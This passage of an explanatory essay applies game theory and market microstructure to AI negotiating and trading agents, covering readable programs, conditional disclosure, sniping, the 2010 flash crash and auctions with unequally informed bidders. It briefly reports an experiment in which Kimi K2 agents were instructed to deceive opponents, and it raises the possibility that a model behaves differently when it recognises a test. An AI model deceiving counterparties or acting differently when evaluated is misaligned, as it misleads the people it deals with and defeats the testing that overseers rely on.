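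Randomising protects the program only if the reader can't predict the random draws. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* with a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. An opponent that learns only these frequencies gains nothing, but one that can also predict the robot's random-number generator wins every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a counterparty that has the weights and the prompt can learn how often an agent would make a given offer, but not whether it will this time. An agent set to always choose the most likely next word loses most of that protection.

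In the game of Chicken, the agent whose program can be read has the advantage. In the car sale, suppose each agent knows the other's limit and either insists on $3,000 of the $4,000 surplus or gives way. If both give way, they split the surplus evenly, and if both insist, there is no deal.

| | Dealership insists | Dealership gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer insists | $0, $0 | $3,000, $1,000 |
| Buyer gives way | $1,000, $3,000 | $2,000, $2,000 |

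*Buyer's gain, then the dealership's.*

If neither agent can read the other's program, there is an equilibrium in which each insists half the time. They lose one deal in four, and each side gains $1,500 on average. Now suppose the buyer's agent reads the dealership's program and finds that it always insists. The buyer's best reply is to give way and take $1,000, which leaves the dealership with $3,000. The buyer would have done better, on average, if its agent had been unable to read the program. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's 1956 argument that an irreversible commitment can help a bargainer. A readable program is one way to make that commitment believable.

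The advantage depends on accurate reading. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the benefit of moving first. In the car sale, if the buyer's agent is confident that the dealership will give way, it may dismiss signs of insistence as a misreading and insist as well. The dealership also has to commit before the buyer does. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that separately developed systems may have incompatible ideas of an acceptable deal and may have committed to them in advance. If both programs always insist, there will be no deal even if they can read each other.

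A readable player is in effect moving first. If it chooses strategy *s* and the reader's best reply is *r*(*s*), the readable player earns *u*(*s*, *r*(*s*)). Being read hurts a player when unpredictability has value, as in matching pennies, where the reader's best reply to any predictable choice is the one that hurts the readable player most. It helps when commitment has value, as in chicken, where the best reply to insisting is to give way, which is what the readable player wants. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove that in zero-sum games the option to simulate an opponent never hurts the reader or helps the player it can read.

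Both effects can arise in the same negotiation. If the dealership can see that the buyer's program accepts any price up to $35,000, it will charge $35,000. If it can see that the program refuses anything above $32,000, and its own floor is $31,000, it will sell at $32,000. But if its floor is $32,500, the buyer's commitment prevents a deal worth $2,500 to the two sides combined.

### When reading builds trust

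Reading another agent's program can help both sides when only a lack of trust prevents a deal. In an example from Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, an investor has $100,000 and a company offers an AI to manage it. The AI could earn $50,000 for the investor and the company to split equally, or the company could have it steal all the money. The investor won't hand over the money without a way to check what the AI will do.

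Now suppose the investor can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. In one equilibrium, the investor runs the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company without checking, while the company supplies an AI that steals 7% of the time. The investor gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Some cheating remains because if the investor never found any, it would stop paying for simulations.

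This arrangement can fail if the AI decides at random and the check reveals only the probabilities. In the version that Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues analyse, the AI can earn $40,000 instead of $50,000. The company can then supply an AI that steals one time in six, which is just rare enough for an investor who has already paid for the check to go ahead. The investor's expected gain is then zero even before subtracting the cost of the check, so the investor doesn't check and stays away again. Randomising protects a readable player in matching pennies, but here it prevents a deal that both sides would gain from. Giving the investor the option of a smaller, safer investment can restore some trust, because the company then has to keep the chance of theft below about 12% to attract the full investment.

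Reading another agent's program can also leave both sides worse off when a deal depends on one of them keeping a secret. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of two business partners, one of whom protects their share of the profits with a password. That partner would refuse the partnership if the other could work out the password by simulating them. An agent that holds payment credentials has the same reason to avoid a counterparty that can read everything.

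### Revealing a fact only to a safe program

The agents in the car sale could avoid failed deals by revealing their limits, but the first to do so would give the other a chance to exploit it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies programs that reveal a private fact only to programs that won't exploit it.

In one example, two countries dispute some territory, and one could get a better offer by proving that its army is strong. But inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could attack, so the strong country refuses inspection. If its rival thinks a strong army is unlikely, the rival offers too little and they go to war. A conditional program would admit the inspectors only if the rival's program would accept the agreed division and not attack. It would reveal nothing to any other program and would respond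 with the strategy that most limited the rival's gains.

In the car sale, each program could commit to revealing its limit and trading at the midpoint of the two limits, provided the other program did the same. With limits of $35,000 and $31,000, they would trade at $33,000. Every worthwhile deal would go through, which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved impossible for any voluntary, unsubsidised procedure under their assumptions. The results don't conflict because Myerson and Satterthwaite's procedures have to give each side a reason not to misstate its limit, while DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that an agent can prove its limit and can't disclose a false one.

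That assumption is hard to satisfy in commerce. An agent might be able to prove what is written in its mandate, but a buyer who would pay $35,000 can write $32,000 there. Principals are therefore still tempted to misstate their limits when they write their instructions. Conditional disclosure is more promising for facts that someone can check independently, such as a car's service record or a supplier's spare capacity.

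The theorem also requires binding commitments and a random signal that all the players trust. Each player must expect at least as much as it would get if the others punished it without revealing their own secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton give a version based on Oesterheld's simulating program, so the programs' texts don't have to match. If each program cooperates unconditionally with 1% probability, a player that cheats can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

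Showing a program to a counterparty can reveal the facts it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the decision-making code separate from the private facts. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the other side's program withheld. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that independently trained neural networks could understand one another's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

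### Language models that read code

Language models can already predict the behaviour of short programs fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, December 2025) tested models on 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to judge whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers disguised the names of the strategies, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. GPT-4o mini was right 49% of the time on the original programs, but 80% when it reasoned step by step. Models found programs that used randomness harder to judge.

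Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent saw its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could also read each other during play. Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't score much better than them.

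The programs read each other's code most in the first round and much less later. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move. A program that can respond to its opponent's last move has less need to read the opponent's code, so this is only a weak test of the one-shot theory. Every agent ran on Kimi K2, so the experiment doesn't show how well models from different developers would read each other's programs.

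### Whether the weights are enough

These agents read about a page of Python, while a language model consists of billions of numbers. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) extends the theory from code to such numerical parameters, but in practice a counterparty learns about a model mainly by running it. It can do some of this with a closed model too, if the developer sells access. But the developer can limit that access or replace the model, whereas the counterparty can run a downloaded copy privately, and that copy never changes.

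An agent that can run another agent's model still doesn't know that agent's prompt or mandate, which can also affect what it does. The three kinds of Kimi K2 agent had the same weights but wrote noticeably different programs. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, the same models got different shares of the surplus when the patience settings in their instructions changed.

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs with only partial information about each other. They used eight simple programs in a prisoner's dilemma and varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity a signal removed. When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome with a signal that removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it.

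They also prove that partial visibility can make no difference. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player wants. If players don't randomise over programs, the stable outcomes are then exactly the same as if neither could read the other's program. An agent with published weights and a private prompt is close to this case if a hidden instruction can make it do anything. The dealership could publish its agent's weights and announce that the agent always insists, but the buyer would have no reason to believe this, since the prompt might tell the agent to give way.

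An agent's weights are more useful for exploiting it than for deciding whether to trust it. A counterparty could run the model with hundreds of plausible prompts and price limits, and record its opening offers, how quickly it concedes and how often it reveals its limit. Open-weight models varied widely in how often they revealed their limits in Liu's simulated negotiations, so it would help to know which kind the agent was using. These tests would be misleading if the agent's real prompt were unusual, or if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

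A firm that combines an open model with a private prompt may face some of the disadvantages of being readable without gaining the ability to make credible commitments. To make them, it would have to show counterparties the instruction that binds its agent and prove that the agent is running under that instruction, while keeping its price limit hidden. A firm with a closed model could do the same without publishing the weights.

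## Trading against better-informed and faster counterparties

Programs owned by rival firms have traded with one another on financial exchanges for more than twenty years, usually without either firm seeing the other's code or knowing whose order it is filling. A firm that offers to trade with anyone can't tell whether the next order comes from someone who needs cash or from someone who knows the firm's price is wrong. Economists have worked out what this ignorance costs, and exchange records are precise enough to measure part of it.

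### Why a dealer quotes two prices

A dealer, or market maker, posts a bid price at which it will buy a share and a higher ask price at which it will sell one. The gap between them, called the spread, normally covers the dealer's costs, but *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that a spread would exist even if the dealer had no costs and made no profit.

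Suppose a share will be worth either $90 or $110, with equal probability. One trader in five knows which. The others trade for personal reasons, such as a promotion or a lost job, and are as likely to buy as to sell. If a dealer bought and sold at $100, it would lose $10 to every informed trader and, on average, earn nothing from the rest.

The dealer can do better by considering what it could infer from a purchase. If the share is worth $110, all the informed traders and half of the others want to buy, so the next trader buys with 60% probability. If it is worth $90, only half of the uninformed traders want to buy, and the probability is 40%. A purchase therefore raises the chance that the share is worth $110 from 50% to 60%, and its expected value to 0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102. A dealer with competitors will ask $102 and, by the same reasoning, bid $98.

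At these prices, an informed trader gains $8 and an uninformed trader loses $2 on average. There are four uninformed traders for each informed one, so the dealer breaks even. If half of all traders were informed, a purchase would raise the probability of $110 to 75%, and the dealer would have to bid $95 and ask $105.

Uninformed traders end up paying for informed traders' gains, even if the two groups never trade with each other. A wider spread reduces the dealer's losses to informed traders and increases its earnings from everyone else, according to a passage quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022).

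An informed trader in Glosten and Milgrom's model may have private information or be unusually good at interpreting public information. Bargaining experiments try to separate an agent's knowledge from its skill, but a dealer loses the same amount to an agent with a tip as to one that runs on a better model and reads the same annual report more accurately.

The dealer also learns from each trade. After a trader buys one share, the dealer raises its bid to $100 and its ask to $103.85. If the share is worth $110, the price takes 40 trades on average to come within a dollar of that. When half of the traders are informed, it takes six. Informed traders make trading more expensive at first, but they correct a wrong price sooner.

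That correction depends on the uninformed traders staying. Suppose they would give up at most $4 to trade now. They accept the $2 cost when a fifth of traders are informed, but they leave when half are informed and the cost is $5. The dealer then faces only informed traders and can avoid losing money only by bidding $90 and asking $110, prices at which nobody gains from trading. The used-car market in the economist George Akerlof's "lemons" model can collapse in a similar way. Glosten and Milgrom add that a market that closes this way stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information comes out another way, because the trades that would have revealed it no longer happen.

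A dealer could keep the market open by accepting a loss at first. If it bid $96 and asked $104, the uninformed traders would stay, and it would lose $1 on average on the first trade. If the first trader bought, the share's expected value would then be $105. Uninformed buyers would pay up to $109, while the dealer would need only $108 to break even, so it could start to recover its loss. But competing dealers could also see the first trade and undercut the dealer. Glosten and Milgrom therefore suggest giving a dealer some monopoly power while limiting its spread, and note that some exchanges already restricted their market makers in this way.

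### How much private information earns

Glosten and Milgrom's traders buy or sell one share at a time. A trader with valuable information would want to trade more, but a large order would reveal that information. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) studies this problem with a single insider, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and competing market makers.

In the one-period version, the market maker sees only the total of everyone's orders and raises the price by *λ* for each unit of net buying. Suppose the insider knows the asset is worth *d* more than its current price. If it buys *x* units, it expects to earn *x*(*d* − *λx*), which is highest when *x* = *d*/(2*λ*). The insider therefore buys just enough for its own order to move the price halfway to the true value.

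The market maker, for its part, chooses *λ* so that the price equals the asset's expected value given the orders it has seen. Nakamura (2026), in *The Privacy Subsidy*, goes through the derivation. Let *σᵥ* be the standard deviation of the asset's value and *σᵤ* that of the noise traders' total order. The insider's and the market maker's choices are consistent only if

*λ* = *σᵥ*/(2*σᵤ*),

and the insider then earns *σᵥσᵤ*/2 on average.

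Nakamura gives illustrative figures for bitcoin, with a *σᵥ* of $3,000 and a *σᵤ* of 1,000 bitcoins per day. The price then rises by $1.50 for each bitcoin of net buying. An insider who knows that bitcoin is worth $3,000 more than its price buys 1,000 bitcoins, pushes the price up by $1,500 and earns $1.5 million. The insider's average daily profit is also $1.5 million, all of it from the noise traders.

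In the formula, the value of a secret depends on how much other people trade for unrelated reasons. If this noise trading doubles, each order moves the price half as much, so the insider trades twice as much and earns twice as much. Without noise trading, the market maker would know that every order came from the insider, and the insider would earn nothing.

Nakamura asks what happens when the market maker has a poorer view of the orders. Some cryptocurrency exchanges hide individual trades to protect their users' privacy. In the model, the exchange adds random noise to the order total its pricing program receives, while trades still settle at their true size. If this noise is as variable as the noise traders' orders, the price rises by only $1.06 per bitcoin. The insider's average profit increases to about $2.12 million a day, and the noise traders' loss falls from $1.5 million to about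 $1.06 million. The rest of the insider's profit, about $1.06 million a day, comes from the people who supply the exchange with money and bitcoins to trade.

Privacy seems to benefit both kinds of trader here only because the exchange's suppliers bear the loss. If the exchange covered that loss with a fee proportional to each trader's volume, and the fee didn't change how much people traded, no one would gain or lose from privacy. These calculations use a one-period model with a fixed pricing rule, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. But a seller whose pricing agent has imprecise information about demand could lose money in the same way, since an informed buyer can order more before the agent raises its price.

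Kyle's insider gets its information for free. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) considers traders who must pay for theirs. If prices revealed everything these traders learned, nobody would pay for research, but without any research, prices would contain no information and research would become profitable again. The paper concludes that prices can reveal only part of what informed traders know, leaving those traders just enough extra gain to cover the cost of research.

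Their worked example shows how large the remaining gap is. Let *c* be the cost of research and *a* a measure of how much traders dislike risk. The variance of the asset's payoff is *e*^(2*ac*) times as large for a trader who only watches the price as for one who has paid for the research. If *ac* is 0.05, the variance is about 10.5% larger. The amount of noise in the market doesn't affect this ratio, because more noise makes research more profitable, and more traders pay for it until the ratio is the same as before.

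By this logic, AI agents that make research cheaper should bring prices closer to what the best-informed traders know, without eliminating their advantage. Cheaper research could also reduce trading. Grossman and Stiglitz expect little trade when almost everyone is informed, because traders then have few differences of opinion to trade on.

### Information that lasts for microseconds

A dealer can also lose money to a trader that is no better informed. Suppose a dealer is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when the price of a related contract jumps, making the share worth £10.02. Everyone sees the jump at the same moment. The dealer sends a cancellation, and five equally fast rivals send orders to buy at £10.00. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, so the dealer's cancellation has only a one-in-six chance of being first. Otherwise, a rival buys the share for two pence less than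 it is worth.

Traders call it sniping, or latency arbitrage, when a fast firm trades against a dealer's outdated quote before the dealer can update it. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) explains that sniping differs from the trading modeled by Kyle and by Glosten and Milgrom because the information is public. The profit comes from the way exchanges process orders and would exist even if all firms had identical equipment. A dealer that expects to lose money to snipers has to widen its spread, just as it would if they had private information. Firms spend heavily on microwave links and offices next to exchanges to be slightly faster than one another.

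Sniping is hard to measure because ordinary market data records only successful orders, which leaves out the traders who lose a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained about 2.2 billion messages sent between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell and cancel. They counted a race when at least two participants tried almost simultaneously to trade against or cancel quotes at the same price, and some succeeded while others failed.

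They found about 537 races a day for the average share in the FTSE 100, Britain's index of large companies, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares.

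An average race was worth only about £2, and in one in five races, the winner had lost money a second later. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that firms competed for about £60 million a year in total in Britain and, by extrapolation, around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for the global figure.

A few firms do most of the racing. The top six accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against old quotes but posted only 42% of the quotes that were hit. So the races mostly moved money from slower firms to faster ones, although even the fastest firms lost money on average when their own quotes were hit in a race.

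Investors pay for this through wider spreads. Outside races, the cost came to about 0.0053% of the amount traded, or £5.30 on a trade of £100,000. The average spread that traders paid was only slightly more than 0.03%, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

A frequent batch auction would remove most of the benefit of being faster. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fills all matching orders at a single price. A firm with a ten-microsecond lead benefits only if news arrives in the last ten microseconds of the interval, which happens one time in 10,000. If the news arrives earlier, the dealer can cancel its old quote before the auction. Even if it can't, several rivals have to outbid one another for the same underpriced share, so the dealer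 receives close to the new value.

A speed bump delays some messages but keeps trading continuous. It protects dealers only if it delays incoming purchases more than the dealers' cancellations. If both were delayed equally, they would still arrive in the same order and the same firm would win. An exchange can instead delay orders that would trade immediately and process cancellations at once.

A dealer could abuse that head start by advertising an attractive price and withdrawing it whenever the market moved while a customer's order was waiting. For ordinary investors, the best quotes would then often disappear. Batch auctions don't favour dealers in this way, but they make everyone wait. If other exchanges kept trading continuously, prices there could change before the auction took place.

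Neither design protects a dealer from a trader with private information. Nakamura shows that in Kyle's model, pooling four periods of noise trading into one batch halves the effect of each order on the price. The insider responds by trading twice as much, and earns twice the profit from the same information because there are more orders to hide among. Batching helps the dealer against a trader that is slightly faster than everyone else, but it may benefit a trader that knows something the others won't learn until next week.

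Aquilina and colleagues calculated the 17% saving from trading under the existing rules. They didn't test a batch auction, in which traders might place different orders. Regulators have had to consider individual speed bumps, including proposals from the Investors' Exchange in 2015, the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016 and the London Metal Exchange in 2019, but as of 2021 they had reached no broad agreement on what to do about high-speed trading. The firms that win most of the races also have a strong reason to defend the present system.

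### When market makers withdraw

Dealers who fear a better-informed or faster trader can widen their spreads or stop quoting. During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American markets briefly ran out of buyers. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

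At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries first bought many of the contracts, then began to resell them. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the official report described high-frequency traders passing contracts around like a "hot potato", trading 27,000 of them while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised trading volume, and the fund's program, which was designed to sell more when volume was higher, sold about 35,000 contracts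 in 13 minutes. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that one lesson regulators drew was that a buyer isn't necessarily easy to find in a busy market.

By 2:45:28 p.m., the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's safeguard then halted trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the halt, and what was in effect a single batch auction set the price at which trading resumed. Prices stabilised and soon began to recover, although the fund's program continued to sell until 2:51.

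By then the trouble had spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some of these trades came from ordinary investors' automatic instructions to sell if the price fell. After market makers withdrew, the only quotes left for some shares were stub quotes, extreme prices that dealers post to satisfy a rule and don't expect anyone to accept.

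In Kyle's terms, the fund was closer to a noise trader than to an insider, since it was hedging and the official account mentions no secret information. Buyers couldn't know that, because they saw only a very large seller who didn't seem to care about the price, and someone with terrible news might behave the same way. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study in which one statistical measure showed unusual signs of informed trading in the E-mini in the hours before the crash. Those signs would have given market makers a reason to be afraid, whether or not anyone had better information.

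Fear of informed traders is only part of the explanation. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days they studied, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. The intermediaries might have stopped buying even if they had known who was selling and why. Many firms also had programs that paused automatically when prices moved sharply. Others hesitated because they didn't know which trades the exchanges would later cancel, according to the official report, quoted in Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash*. A firm that bought at a very low price and resold at a higher one could face a large loss if an exchange cancelled only the purchase.

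Kirilenko and colleagues compared how accounts responded to price changes during the crash and on the three previous days. High-frequency traders responded the same way in both periods, but slower market makers responded differently during the crash. On the earlier days, prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders bought and stay higher for 20 seconds, which is what one would expect if they were sniping old quotes. No E-mini trader was obliged to keep quoting, so the slower market makers were free to leave.

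A simulation suggests that market makers may be hurt more by a few informed traders than by many. In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (June 2026), Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin used reinforcement learning to train four kinds of market maker, none of them a language model. Only two kinds received a rough estimate of the asset's true value. The researchers varied the share of informed traders among the customers from 1% to 100%.

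In a calm market with 1% of traders informed, the four market makers together lost 1.18 units of wealth per session. With 5% informed they gained 4.49, and with 90% they gained 14.92. When few traders were informed, bursts of orders from other customers pushed the price away from the true value, and it snapped back while the market makers were holding large positions. When most traders were informed, they corrected small pricing errors before the market makers had built up large positions. The market makers' average spreads hardly changed with the share of informed traders, so wider spreads don't explain the improvement.

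Results were more erratic in a volatile market. Combined wealth was 12.82 with every trader informed but only 2.69 with 99% informed. Informed traders are also less dangerous to the market maker in the simulation than in Glosten and Milgrom's model, because they keep trading at the normal rate and paying the spread when the price is right, and the exchange pays the market maker a small rebate on each trade. In a real market, traders who were all informed would have little reason to trade. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that dealers benefit from quick price corrections than that they should welcome insiders.

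### What carries over to agents that talk

Glosten and Milgrom's argument applies to any agent that posts a price which counterparties can accept or ignore, even if trading is slow and there is no exchange. Suppose a freight company's agent offers every customer the same rate for next week's shipments. Customers whose agents have learned that a rival carrier is about to stop service will book immediately, and the company will discover too late that it could have charged more. To break even, it has to raise its rate for everyone.

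Unlike a dealer on an anonymous exchange, the freight agent can ask who is booking and why. This could make its prices fairer to uninformed customers. In the earlier example of a share worth $90 or $110, a dealer that could divide its customers into two equal groups, with 10% informed in one and 30% in the other, would ask $101 from the first group and $103 from the second, instead of $102 from both. But informed agents would try to pass as members of the first group, and a language model can easily invent an innocent reason for wanting to trade. The dealer would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as a long record of regular purchases. Identifying the model behind an agent would help less, because two agents on the same model can have principals who know very different things.

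In a private negotiation, it is harder for a buyer to hide its orders among those of other traders, as the insider in Kyle's model does. A supplier that receives a request for 10,000 units knows who wants them. A buyer's agent can still conceal how much it needs by asking ten suppliers for 1,000 units each. Each supplier then sees an ordinary order and doesn't raise its price as it would for the full amount. A marketplace that handled all ten requests could see the total and would have to decide whether to tell the suppliers.

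Microseconds won't matter to these agents, because a language model can take a second to answer, which is 100,000 times as long as the ten-microsecond margins in London. Reply speed matters mainly where a buyer takes the first acceptable offer. Offers that stay open too long are a bigger risk. An agent that promises a price for 24 hours lets its counterparty wait for news and accept only if the price has become a bargain. The agent can protect itself by letting offers expire within minutes or by reserving the right to confirm the price before a deal becomes final. The second option has the same weakness as a speed bump, since a seller could advertise prices that it rarely honours. A buyer could also run something like a batch auction, collecting offers until noon and comparing them at once, so that suppliers with slower agents have the same chance as the others.

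Withdrawal may be the hardest problem to solve through communication. Many trading firms' programs paused at about the same time in 2010, even though they were separate. Commercial agents mostly run on a few developers' models, which could make them more likely to judge the same event dangerous and stop dealing at the same time, though differences in their instructions might prevent this. A principal can decide in advance what should make its agent stop and start again. Five seconds was long enough for trading programs to place new orders in the E-mini market, but a person will need much longer to find out why a supplier's agent has stopped quoting.

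## Auctions with unequally informed bidders

A buyer that collects offers until noon and takes the best one is holding an auction. Each supplier's agent has to think about what its rivals know as well as what the buyer knows. How much the rivals' knowledge matters depends on where the item's value comes from.

In a private-value auction, each bidder knows how much it values the item and would learn nothing about that value from the other bidders. Rasmusen (2006), in *Auctions*, gives the example of antique chairs sold to people who won't resell them. In a common-value auction, such as a sale of drilling rights, the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody is sure how much. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) points out that most real auctions mix the two.

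With private values, the right rules can make rivals' information irrelevant. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An agent that values an item at $80 can't do better than bid $80. A lower bid reduces its chance of winning without reducing the price, and a higher bid changes the outcome only when the agent wins and pays more than $80. This reasoning fails if the agent has to estimate the value, because the other bids are then evidence of what the item is worth.

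### The winner's curse

Suppose four agents bid for a used car that any of them could resell for the same amount. Each agent's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within $5,000 of the true resale price. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the four is on average $3,000 too high. If each agent bids its estimate and the winner pays its own bid, the winner loses $3,000 on average.

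This is the winner's curse, and more bidders make it worse. The highest estimate is about $1,700 too high with two bidders and about $4,100 too high with ten. To avoid the curse, an agent has to ask what the car would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. In Rasmusen's version of this auction, where bidders have no other information about the car's value, each bids $5,000 below its estimate in equilibrium. On average, the winner then pays $2,000 less than the car is worth.

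People often don't make this correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses a 1997 experiment by Avery and Kagel in which two bidders each saw a number between 1 and 4 and competed in a second-price auction for an item worth the sum of the two numbers. In equilibrium, each bidder would bid twice their own number. Inexperienced bidders instead bid close to their own number plus 2.5, the average value of the other bidder's number. Someone who saw 1.5 would bid 4 instead of 3, forgetting that they would usually win only when the other number was low. Experienced bidders came closer to the equilibrium.

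An agent that understands the winner's curse should bid even less against rivals that don't. Rasmusen explains that beating a bidder that habitually bids too much is a sign that the winner has greatly overestimated the item's value. A reputation for aggressive bidding can therefore be profitable. In an auction like Avery and Kagel's, but with numbers from 0 to 100, there is an equilibrium in which one bidder bids ten times its own number and the other bids only 10/9 of its own. The aggressive bidder wins about 94% of the time.

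Knowing the name of an opponent's model could be more valuable here than in the bargaining experiments, where tough models were tough against everyone. If agents on one model are known to bid aggressively, rivals have reason to hold back, which makes the aggression safer. But Rasmusen notes that this kind of equilibrium doesn't exist in first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, or in second-price auctions with three or more bidders. People also respond less than theory predicts. When Avery and Kagel gave one bidder a known bonus of 1 for winning, that bidder should in theory have won every auction but won only 62% to 71%.

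### When one bidder knows the value

*Competitive bidding and proprietary information* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber, 1983) analyses auctions in which one bidder has private information about a common value and the others have only public information. For example, two agents might bid in a first-price auction for an item whose value, *v*, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. One agent knows *v* and the other knows only the range. In equilibrium, the informed agent bids *v*/2, and the uninformed agent picks a bid at random between $0 and $0.50.

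Neither agent can do better by bidding differently. If the informed agent bids *b*, it wins with probability 2*b* and gains *v* − *b*, so its expected gain is 2*b*(*v* − *b*). This is highest at *b* = *v*/2, where it equals *v*²/2. Averaged over all values, the informed agent earns 1/6 of a dollar, or about 17 cents.

If the uninformed agent bids *b*, it wins only when *v*/2 is less than *b*, or when *v* is less than 2*b*. Items in that range are worth *b* on average, which is what the agent pays, so it breaks even with any bid up to 50 cents. A higher bid would always win, but the agent would pay more than 50 cents for an item worth 50 cents on average.

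The seller gets the rest of the average value, 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, or about 33 cents. If both agents knew the value, or neither did, competition would raise the average price to 50 cents, so the informed agent's 17 cents comes entirely from the seller. Unlike in bargaining with private limits, no gains from trade are lost, because the item is worth the same to both agents.

Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, explain why the less informed agent can't simply stay out in equilibrium, even though it expects to earn nothing by bidding. Without competition, the informed agent would bid next to nothing, and the less informed agent could then profit by bidding slightly more.

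The uninformed agent also has to be unpredictable, like a player in matching pennies. Suppose it always bids the average value of 50 cents and the informed agent knows this. The informed agent will bid a fraction of a cent more when the item is worth over 50 cents, and otherwise let the uninformed agent win. The uninformed agent then loses 12.5 cents on average. The informed agent earns 12.5 cents on average, less than the 17 it would earn in equilibrium, because it has to pay 50 cents for every item it wins. The seller gets 50 cents, which is the item's full average value.

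More uninformed bidders wouldn't help the seller, because they would each bid more cautiously and the distribution of the highest uninformed bid would stay the same. A second bidder with the same private information would help a great deal, because the two would compete away the whole information rent. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) suggests that a bidder's profit depends more on how private its information is than on how accurate it is. Two bidders with the same good estimate earn nothing, while a third with a worse but independent estimate may make a profit. By this reasoning, agents that run on the same model and read the same public documents could all reach the same excellent estimate and earn nothing from it.

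### Oil leases next to known fields

US government sales of offshore drilling rights allow a direct test, because the records show which firms could know more. A firm that has drilled on one tract knows more than its rivals about the tract next door. Hendricks and Porter studied first-price auctions of 114 such tracts off Louisiana and Texas between 1959 and 1969. They called firms that owned an adjacent tract "neighbours" and used later production records to estimate what each tract had been worth.

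At least one neighbour bid on 83% of the tracts, and at least one other firm bid on 68%. Neighbours won 62% of the tracts they bid on and kept about 44% of the value of the tracts they won. The other firms made almost no profit on average, as the theory predicts. They lost money on tracts where no neighbour had bid and made money on tracts where they had outbid a neighbour. A neighbour's bid helped predict how much oil revenue a tract would yield, while the other firms' bids added little to the prediction.

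For comparison, Hendricks and Porter looked at tracts in undrilled areas, where firms had only seismic surveys and were about equally informed.

| | Undrilled areas | Next to known deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a tract | $5.3 million | $13.5 million |
| Average number of bidders | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Winner's average net profit | $1.2 million | $4.6 million |
| Government's share of the value | 77% | 66% |

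*US offshore tracts sold from 1954 to 1969, in 1972 dollars.*

The tracts next to known deposits were safer and more valuable, yet they attracted fewer bidders. This makes sense if firms without inside knowledge feared winning only the bad tracts.

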